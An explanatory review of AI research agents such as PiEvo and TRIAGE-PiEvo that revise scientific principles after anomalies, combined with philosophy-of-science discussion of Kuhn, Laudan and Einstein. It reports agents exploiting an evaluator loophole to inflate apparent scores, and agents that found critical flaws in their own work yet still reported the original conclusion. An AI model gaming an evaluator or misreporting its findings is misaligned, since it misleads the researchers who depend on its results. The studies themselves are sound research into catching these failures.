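Pu and colleagues tested PiEvo on nanohelices, biologically active molecules, superconductors and palladium compounds. Each run allowed 24 experiments, all of which were queries to a surrogate model trained to predict the results of real measurements or detailed simulations. The score is the best result as a percentage of a reference value. PiEvo averaged 90.8% with the model Qwen3-32B and 93.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. PiFlow, the group's earlier system, which uses fixed principles, averaged 70.0% and 71.1%.

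About half of that gap comes from including the molecule task in the average, where the reference is not an upper limit and PiEvo scored about 150%. On the other three tasks, the averages with Qwen3-32B were 71.4% for PiEvo and 61.3% for PiFlow. New principles helped the search, since switching them off lowered the nanohelix score from 96.4% to 85.9%. This doesn't show that the principles are true, because a false principle can still lead to good designs.

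Pu and colleagues present one nanohelix run as the discovery of a physical mechanism. In the first round, the agent proposed a toroidal resonance, in which current circulates as if around a doughnut, and reached a response of 1.806 out of a possible 2. Later, a coil with 9.8 turns gave a strong response, which was an anomaly because one of the agent's principles required a whole number of turns. The agent then proposed that the coil's angle matters, and its final principle requires an angle between 45 and 70 degrees, or between 30 and 45 if the coil is long enough. The best response rose only to 1.826.

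The researchers then confirmed the toroidal mechanism with a detailed simulation of a coil they describe as optimized. It has a radius of 25 nanometres and 60 nanometres between turns, so by the agent's own formula its angle is

arctan(60 / (2π × 25)) = 21°.

The final principle predicts a weak response at that angle. The simulation therefore supports the mechanism the agent named before it saw any anomalies, but is evidence against the condition the agent added in response to an anomaly.

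Pu and colleagues also prove that PiEvo's performance approaches the best possible. The proof assumes that each time an anomaly triggers a proposal, the language model has at least some fixed chance of suggesting a principle close to the truth. The agents in the studies by Wiemann and colleagues and by Sheshadri and colleagues had difficulty coming up with the right idea. Even if the assumption holds, such a principle may take many experiments to appear. If the chance were 5% per proposal, with a proposal every second experiment, it would take 40 experiments on average, and PiEvo had 24.

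### The same surprise from seven sources

Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-PIEVO*, set out to repair a different fault: PiEvo takes the reliability of every result for granted. They define the anomaly score of a result as

*s* = |*y* − *ŷ*| / *σ*,

where *y* is the observed value, *ŷ* the predicted value and *σ* the uncertainty of the prediction. If the agent predicts 50 with an uncertainty of 4 and observes 70, the score is 20 / 4 = 5. A new mechanism that adds 20 to the true value gives this score, and so does a faulty sensor that adds 20 to the reading. Bayesian surprise, the measure behind AutoDiscovery, has the same limitation.

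Li and colleagues list seven possible sources of an anomaly:

- random noise in the measurement
- a faulty device
- a failed run, such as a timeout that returns a default value
- an error in the surrogate model
- a design unlike those the evaluator can handle
- a gradual change in conditions
- a new mechanism

Only a new mechanism justifies changing a principle. The other six are a checklist of the auxiliary assumptions that may be at fault instead, as in the Duhem-Quine problem.

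A score above 0.85 counts as an anomaly. Under the formula above, this threshold would flag about 40% of results even if every prediction were sound and its uncertainty accurate. PiEvo converts the same kind of ratio to a scale from 0 to 1 by calculating 1 − *e*⁻ˢ. On that scale, 0.85 corresponds to *s* = 1.9 and would flag about 6% of results, so the threshold seems more likely to have been meant for that scale. A low threshold does less harm in TRIAGE than in PiEvo because an anomaly only triggers further checks, but each check requires an extra measurement.

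### How probable a new mechanism must be

The decision to revise can go wrong in two ways, and Li and colleagues give each a cost:

| Decision | The anomaly is an artifact | The anomaly is a new mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the principles | Cost of a false revision, *F* | No cost |
| Keep the principles | No cost | Cost of a missed mechanism, *M* |

Let *q* be the probability that the anomaly comes from a new mechanism. Revising has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*, and keeping the principles has an expected cost of *qM*. Revising is better when

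(1 − *q*)*F* < *qM*, which means *q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false revision is 20 times as bad as a missed mechanism, the agent should revise only when *q* exceeds 20/21, or about 0.95. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

The evidence an agent needs depends heavily on how much worse it is to change the theory wrongly than to miss a new mechanism. Suppose one anomaly in ten comes from a new mechanism, so the odds start at 1 to 9. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the agent needs evidence that is 180 times as likely under a new mechanism as under an artifact. If the two errors are equally bad, evidence that is nine times as likely is enough.

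Li and colleagues argue that *F* is much larger than *M*, because a false principle distorts every later prediction, while keeping the old principles only delays a discovery. They give no values for *F* or *M*, and their software never calculates *q*. They use the formula to argue for caution, which the software applies through fixed checks.

Two features of TRIAGE-PiEvo itself weaken the argument. It can retract a principle, which makes a false revision less harmful. Its runs also end after 24 experiments, so a postponed discovery may never happen. Both bring the harm of a false revision closer to that of a delay, which lowers the threshold for changing the theory.

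### Three checks and a retraction

An anomaly has to pass three checks before it can change an accepted principle, and each one that it passes permits a further use of the result:

| Check | What the software does | What it rules out | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Measures the same design again on the same channel (the instrument or program that gave the result) | Random noise and failed runs | Using the result to guide the search |
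| Independent channel | Measures the same design on a different channel | A fault in one channel | Making a new principle provisional |
| Held-out cases | Has an independent evaluator test the principle on designs set aside before the run | Surrogate errors, unfamiliar designs and changing conditions | Accepting the principle |

In the repeat and independent-channel checks, the two measurements must agree to within 0.12. On the held-out cases, a gain of at least 0.16 supports the principle, a loss of at least 0.16 contradicts it, and anything in between is uninformative. The software accepts a principle after two supporting results and no contradictions.

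A physics experiment from 2011 shows why repeating a measurement is not enough to confirm an anomaly. The OPERA team in Italy found that neutrinos from CERN seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The team repeated the experiment with much shorter pulses and got 62 nanoseconds. The main cause was a loose fibre-optic cable, which affected both measurements equally. ICARUS, a separate detector in the same laboratory, found that the neutrinos travelled at the speed of light. In TRIAGE's terms, the anomaly passed the repeat check but failed on an independent channel.

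The software also keeps a trust score for each channel, which falls when the channel's readings disagree with those of other channels, and uses the scores to choose which channel does the checking. Even a trusted channel can't confirm its own anomalies. The part of the system that proposes designs has no access to the verification records, so it can't tailor its proposals to pass verification.

Acceptance isn't final. A single contradicting held-out result retracts a principle, along with every principle derived from it. This allows quick recovery from a mistake but exposes true principles to bad luck. If each new test had a 5% chance of wrongly contradicting a true principle, the chance of losing that principle within ten independent tests would be

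1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

TRIAGE-PiEvo checks surprises carefully before accepting a principle, but it doesn't require a second contradiction before dropping one.

### Where the gains come from

Li and colleagues ran the system on PiEvo's four tasks, again with 24 experiments per run, and compared it with seven other agents. The table gives average scores over the four tasks:

| Base model | PiEvo | Best other system | TRIAGE-PiEvo |
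|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.4% | AI Researcher, 64.8% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | PiFlow, 68.5% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.9% | ReAct, 75.9% | 83.4% |

TRIAGE-PiEvo beat its strongest competitor by 7.5 to 11.8 points. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest of the three models, PiEvo did worse than the most basic agent tested, which scored 65.7%. PiEvo's advantage over simpler agents may therefore depend on the base model. Each figure comes from three runs per task, and some results varied widely. With Qwen3-235B, for example, the nanohelix score rose from 65.5% to 72.9%, but the standard deviations were 22 and 18 points.

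The checks are not the only change from PiEvo. TRIAGE-PiEvo also has a new search method, which divides the experiments between improving the best designs, trying unfamiliar ones, and testing designs on which rival principles disagree. Li and colleagues adapted it from *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026), which leaves open whether this kind of exploration leads to real discoveries. A smaller experiment, with eight tests per run, separates the two changes:

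| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| New search and checks | 66.0% |
| PiEvo | 64.8% |
| New search without checks | 62.7% |
| Checks without new search | 60.6% |

Adding only the checks to PiEvo lowered its score by about four points. The checks improved the score only when combined with the new search, and the full system beat PiEvo by just 1.2 points. Li and colleagues explain that these tasks contain little bad data for the checks to catch. The checks are also less useful here because the evaluators are surrogate models. The superconductor evaluator, for example, always returns the same value for the same formula, so repeating a measurement can't expose an error.

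### Planted faults and planted mechanisms

Li and colleagues tested how the checks handle bad data by deliberately introducing faults, such as random spikes, miscalibrated channels and surrogate models that gave absurdly high scores to unfamiliar designs. PiEvo accepted the bad evidence in all 96 test conditions, while TRIAGE-PiEvo never did. They also planted 144 real effects, such as a sudden jump in the outcome above a certain threshold. TRIAGE-PiEvo found all of them, and PiEvo found 83%. According to Li and colleagues, PiEvo missed some because false evidence had already misdirected it. If so, this directly supports treating false revisions as harmful.

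The perfect scores show that the software works as intended, but not that real anomalies divide up as neatly as the test cases. The researchers designed the random faults to fail the repeat check, the channel faults to fail on an independent channel, and the surrogate errors to fail on held-out cases. They also made the planted effects large enough to pass. As the paper acknowledges, the results follow from the logic of the checks.

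Another test is more informative because the agent could gain from the fault, a loophole in the evaluator that gave high scores to physically unstable designs. PiEvo accepted an average of 5.3 such designs per run and reached an apparent score of 0.89, but its true score was 0.44. TRIAGE-PiEvo accepted none, and its true score was higher, at 0.64, despite a lower apparent score of 0.75.

The researchers also tested retraction by reversing the objective in round 17 of a run, so that the best designs became the worst. TRIAGE retracted the outdated principle and its descendants in round 18 and came within 5% of the new optimum by round 23, while PiEvo did not recover.

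### Adding the checks to other agents

Li and colleagues then attached TRIAGE to three other research systems, on optimization tasks from the benchmark in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. The table compares each system alone, with an instruction to review its own work, and with TRIAGE:

| System | False evidence accepted: alone | With self-review | With TRIAGE | Verified score: alone | With TRIAGE |
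|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchHarness | 38.4% | 35.2% | 14.2% | 0.230 | 0.328 |
| AI-Researcher | 32.6% | 29.8% | 11.8% | 0.284 | 0.371 |
| Claude Code | 29.4% | 26.8% | 9.6% | 0.298 | 0.395 |

This is the best evidence for TRIAGE, because an external program calculated the verified scores and the researchers had not designed the systems around the checks. False evidence fell by more than 60% in each system, though the checks still missed some. They increased token use by about 50%.

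Self-review hardly helped, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* suggests why. In 82.5% of the 800 runs it examined, the agent found a critical flaw in its own review and still reported the original conclusion. An AI judge produced that count, and the paper treats such labels as less certain than others. It argues that self-review only adds text unless something outside the agent forces the conclusion to change. TRIAGE does this by keeping a principle that fails the checks out of the accepted set, whatever the agent writes about it.

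Li and colleagues did not test TRIAGE on the benchmark's 70 open-ended tasks, which have no measurable target. On those tasks, an agent would first have to decide what counts as a held-out case.

### The price of caution

A stricter gate can reject real discoveries as well as artifacts. Li and colleagues measured this on tasks without planted faults by varying how many supporting held-out results a principle needs:

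| Supporting results required | False revisions | Real mechanisms accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 (the standard setting) | 4.8% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 71.8% |

Requiring a third result lowered the share of real mechanisms found by about 20 percentage points and did not reduce false revisions, which rose slightly, probably by chance. When the researchers let a repeat on the same channel count as independent evidence, the rate of false revisions rose to 45.8%, so most of the protection comes from independence rather than repetition. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers identified real mechanisms in tasks where nobody had planted any, so these percentages are less certain than those from the planted tests.

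They can still be roughly compared with the threshold of 0.95. If 4.8% is the share of artifacts that lead to a revision, a real mechanism is about 19 times (92.4 / 4.8) as likely as an artifact to lead to one. An accepted revision is then right 95% of the time if half of all anomalies are real, but only 68% of the time if one in ten is. TRIAGE doesn't adjust for this, so the same gate can be strict enough in one field and far too lenient in another.

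The checks are hardest on effects that researchers can't yet reproduce. Fast radio bursts are flashes of radio waves that last milliseconds and appear to come from beyond our galaxy. At first, only the Parkes telescope in Australia had detected any, which raised doubts about whether they came from space. *Fast Radio Burst Discovered in the Arecibo Pulsar ALFA Survey* (Spitler, Cordes and colleagues, 2014) reported one detected with the Arecibo telescope. Early follow-up found no more bursts from the same source, but *A Repeating Fast Radio Burst* (2016) reported ten more.

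The doubts were reasonable, and TRIAGE would also have been right to withhold acceptance. But when a repeat disagrees with the original measurement, its published algorithm replaces the original value with the repeated one in the record that guides the search. If a burst were followed by silence, the record would contain only the silence, and nothing in it would direct the search back to the burst. Keeping both values and scheduling more repeats would keep the burst open to investigation without changing any principle.

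No threshold can help if the agent never proposes the right principle, and PiEvo's prompt limits what it may propose. Under the prompt, the agent should propose a new principle only when its confidence in the best existing one is low. When confidence is high, it should keep that principle and add exceptions or boundary conditions, which Chinn and Brewer would call changing the periphery. This may be how the nanohelix principle acquired an angle condition with an exception for long coils.

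The task descriptions also restrict the vocabulary. The nanohelix description rules out principles that go beyond the listed parameters, such as quantum or electronic effects, and the description for palladium compounds forbids any mention of quantum theory. These limits keep the principles testable with the available data. They also mean that PiEvo can combine the listed quantities in new ways but can't add an unlisted one to the experiments, even if an anomaly depends on it.

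## Does revising a concept depend on noticing anomalies?

An agent that is free to introduce new concepts, unlike PiEvo, could still fail to revise its old ones because it doesn't notice anomalies. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A researcher revises a conceptual framework only after seeing it fail.
2. The failures of a framework appear as anomalies.
3. An agent that ignores anomalies, or absorbs each one with a small adjustment, never sees its framework fail.

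If all three are true, such an agent will never revise its framework, however capable it is otherwise.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made the best-known version of this argument in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where he writes that discovery "commences with the awareness of anomaly". Scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. They set most anomalies aside, and Kuhn thinks they are right to, since a scientist who stopped to investigate every one would get little done. But some anomalies remain unsolved after repeated attempts or threaten the paradigm's basic assumptions. As these accumulate, the field enters a crisis and researchers begin to propose rival frameworks. Even then, Kuhn argues, they don't abandon the old paradigm until they have another to replace it.

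Kuhn illustrates the third premise with a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people named the odd cards as ordinary ones without hesitating. Even with 40 times the exposure they needed for normal cards, they misidentified more than 10% of the odd ones. The experiment also complicates the argument, because it suggests that people notice an anomaly more easily once they have a category for it, so noticing and concepts may depend on each other.

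### Revision without a failed prediction

The first premise is the weakest. Albert Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, opens with a theory that gave the right answer in two incompatible ways. Suppose a wire 0.1 metres long and a magnet with a field of 0.5 tesla pass each other at 2 metres per second. The voltage in the wire is

0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 volts.

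Physicists of the time explained the voltage from a moving wire by a magnetic force on the charges in the wire, with no electric field. They explained the same voltage from a moving magnet by an electric field that the magnet's motion creates. A voltmeter reads 0.1 volts in both cases, so the measurement gave them no reason to doubt the theory. Einstein objected that the theory treated the two cases differently when the phenomena show no such difference.

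Einstein removed the asymmetry by requiring the laws of physics and the speed of light to be the same for all observers in uniform motion. This forced a change in the concept of simultaneity, because two distant events can happen at the same time for one observer and at different times for another. The paper's second paragraph also mentions the failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. So Einstein knew of anomalies, although his argument starts from the asymmetry.

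Laudan gave a general account of such cases in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He distinguishes empirical problems, which include anomalies, from conceptual problems. A theory has a conceptual problem if it is inconsistent or vague, or if it conflicts with another theory that scientists have good reason to accept. One of Laudan's examples is Michael Faraday's early model of electricity, which was meant to do without forces acting at a distance. The chemist Robert Hare pointed out that it still needed them over short distances. According to Laudan, criticism of this kind led Faraday towards the concept of a field.

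Kuhn's partial reply was that Leibniz and others criticised Newton's absolute space on logical grounds around 1700, but didn't connect the criticism to any observation, and it faded for well over a century. It revived when physicists were trying to measure motion through the ether. This suggests that a conceptual problem has more influence when an anomaly accompanies it. But in a 1969 postscript, Kuhn described crises as only "the usual prelude" to revolutions, so he did not insist that they were necessary.

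Computer systems can also add concepts without meeting an anomaly. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, list several gaps that can drive a system to change its concepts, including inconsistency and the lack of a usable concept as well as prediction error. They count a new concept as productive if it meets two conditions. It must make some problems solvable that the system could not solve before with the same search effort, and it must repay its own cost:

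length of the definition + length of all solutions using it < length of all solutions without it.

A new concept can be useful because it shortens solutions, even when no prediction has failed. Suppose a definition takes 20 symbols and shortens each solution from 12 symbols to 8. Over ten problems, the total falls from 120 symbols to 20 + 80 = 100. Over four problems, it rises from 48 to 52. DreamCoder, a program-writing system that Cao and Yang discuss, adds concepts in a similar way. Working in a formal language, it solves a set of tasks supplied by people, turns recurring pieces of code into named functions, and uses those functions to solve later tasks. No failed prediction prompts the new functions.

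Even if these objections hold, anomalies are still one main route to new concepts, and every new concept needs tests that could refute it, however it arose. In 1913, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso used an early version of general relativity to calculate the shift in Mercury's orbit. They got 18 arcseconds per century instead of the unexplained 43, which only the final version produced. An agent that explained away this mismatch couldn't have used the test to tell the two versions apart. How an agent handles contrary results therefore matters even when an anomaly didn't prompt the new concept.

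Cao and Yang add that such tests may come late. They argue that concepts such as entropy and the gene proved useful through later theories and experiments, which nobody could have scored in advance. An agent that keeps only concepts with an immediate benefit may discard ones that would become useful later.

### Diagnoses without new methods

Noticing anomalies might still be enough for conceptual revision, even if it isn't necessary. The community of 936 agents provides some evidence, because its agents reported many failures. Its largest research topic was continual learning, which aims to train a model on one task after another without losing earlier skills. Maier describes a comparison between the community's 125 core studies on this topic and 166 papers that major conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026:

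| What the paper did | Agent studies | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built but didn't propose a solution. When agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

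The first row measures novelty broadly. A paper can introduce a benchmark without any new concept, so the 20% may overstate how often agents introduced new concepts. A separate coding addresses the question more directly by sorting papers into those that introduce a new concept, rename an existing one, or do neither. Separating out renaming matters because an agent that calls forgetting "skill erosion" has changed its wording but can't ask any new questions. Maier doesn't say who assigned the categories or how consistently.

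These agents had noticed that something failed, so inattention to anomalies can't explain why they stopped there. They may instead lack the ability to construct an idea that could replace the failing one. Wiemann et al. and Sheshadri et al. found a similar weakness in their agents, which often failed to think of the right hypothesis.

But the comparison exaggerates the gap. Conferences select for novelty, whereas the agent studies had passed no such filter. About 25 of the 125 agent studies introduced something new. If a conference that accepts a quarter of submissions had taken 31 of the 125 and chosen all the novel ones first, the share would have been

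25 / 31 = 81%.

Real reviewers don't select that well, so this is an upper limit. The comparison with 202 human preprints avoids this problem because no conference had selected them. In that comparison, the text-only judges scored human papers just 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance on a ten-point scale. The agents also had less reason to propose solutions, since their community gave full credit for a negative result.

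### Rejecting a theory without replacing it

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the second ability more directly, in a simulated world of 36 machines and other objects on five derelict spaceships. A demonstration teaches the agent that every object is a separate individual that works at its own rate, which is exactly right within the demonstration. Elsewhere, several objects can belong to one hidden individual, which acts once per clock tick and rotates among them.

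The agent sees only the effects, and each has a plausible explanation that leaves the taught theory in place:

| What the agent can observe | Explanation that keeps the theory | True cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two printers on different ships never run in the same tick | They share a power supply | One individual takes turns between them |
| One beacon is silent exactly when a distant one answers | They share a radio channel | One individual takes turns between them |
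| The registry counts far fewer individuals than there are objects | It merges entries by an undocumented rule | It counts the hidden individuals correctly |

An agent could therefore account for each anomaly separately, as the third premise describes. To explain them together, it needs a concept that appears in neither the world's instruments nor its instructions. The researchers looked for three changes in the agent's notes: rejecting the rule that each object is an individual, proposing a hidden label that several objects share, and restating the laws in new variables.

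Eleven models worked in a simple scaffold with 200 actions per run. When they had to find the concepts themselves, they rejected the taught rule in 46.1% of runs on average, but none restated the laws in new variables or proposed the hidden label. Two newer agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, did better in their developers' own scaffolds. Each rejected the rule in all eight of its runs, and Claude also restated the laws in new variables in five, but neither proposed the hidden label.

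Seeing that a theory fails is therefore not enough to replace it. But missing evidence was also a large part of the difficulty. Only 11 of the 512 runs by the eleven models gathered all the evidence for any one of the three changes. The zeros are therefore a poor guide to what these models would do with the full evidence, though the few runs that had it for one of the two new concepts did not state that concept either. Nobody has yet measured how well people do in this world.

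Getting agents to run more tests hardly helped. A scaffold that prompted five of the models for tests that could refute their explanations cut runs without any intervention from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39, but the average number of findings, out of a possible 18, rose by only about 0.25, which could be chance. When the researchers instead supplied the concepts at the start, interventions nearly tripled, from 5.0 to 14.8 per run, but agents made only about one more finding. The concepts described what kind of mechanism to test for, but not where to find the evidence.

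At the end of each run, the agent had to predict three instrument readings after an intervention it had never seen. In one run without supplied concepts, Claude Fable 5.1 restated the laws, got two readings exactly right and missed the third by one. Its five runs with new variables are good evidence that an agent can change its vocabulary after anomalies, but they can't show that anomalies are necessary, because the researchers designed the world so that anomalies would point to the new concepts.

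### New vocabulary or new parameters?

The three responses to Mercury's orbit help in judging claims that other systems also revise their own representations. Hall changed a parameter, the exponent in Newton's law. Le Verrier added an object of a familiar kind, a planet. Einstein changed the vocabulary, replacing a force between bodies with the curvature of space and time. *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents* (2026) argues that an artificial scientist must make the same distinction, by telling whether a failure comes from poor parameters or too little data, or from the language of the theory.

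Wang and Buehler (2026), in *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, make one of the most explicit claims of this kind. In their main example, one part of the system, the Builder, proposes formulas for which parts of a protein are most flexible. Another, the Breaker, chooses proteins that are likely to expose a formula's faults. The software accepts a revision only if it reduces

bits needed to state the formula + bits needed to record its errors.

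It accepted 25 of 388 proposed edits over four rounds. In the third round, the Breaker chose a protein that bends at a hinge, and the Builder dropped several terms that had worked for stiffer proteins. So this system did respond to contrary results by changing the structure of its formula. The final version is

flexibility = −0.133 + 0.224 × *φ* × *ψ*,

where *φ* measures how soft the protein is at a given point and *ψ* how much that point takes part in the protein's slowest overall motion. At a point with *φ* = 1, the predicted flexibility is 0.60 standard deviations above the protein's average if *ψ* is 3.27, but only 0.15 if *ψ* is 1.27. Softness therefore matters more where the whole protein bends.

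The formula gained a new structure as well as new parameters, but its vocabulary hardly changed. Wang and Buehler call the product "mode-conditioned compliance" and treat it as a new type of quantity. But the system calculated both factors from quantities it had at the start, and its first revision already included a product of two terms. They define a new combination within an existing vocabulary as search rather than discovery. They also identified the change of vocabulary in an analysis after the run.

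The second example is weaker because the system selected an existing concept. It had to explain how a network of fibres stretches, and it chose a model that uses the fibres' directions over one that uses only their number. It recorded the directions in an orientation tensor, a standard tool in mechanics.

*EvoSCM* (2026) describes an agent that states its beliefs as causal models and revises them after experiments. This lets a reader check whether a revision added a variable or only changed the links and numbers among the old ones. A reader could not tell this from a higher benchmark score. PiEvo's new principles, for example, improved its designs without adding a new quantity.

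In mathematics, an agent can produce an important result without revising existing concepts. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) reports new results on five problems from a community of agents that chose their own directions. The results include an arrangement of 604 spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, and a new infinite family of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The agents also proved theorems explaining why their constructions work. Mathematicians had already posed the problems in existing terms, but the proofs may contain new concepts. The agents' raw dialogues are public, so mathematicians can check for new concepts and see whether any came from a failed construction.
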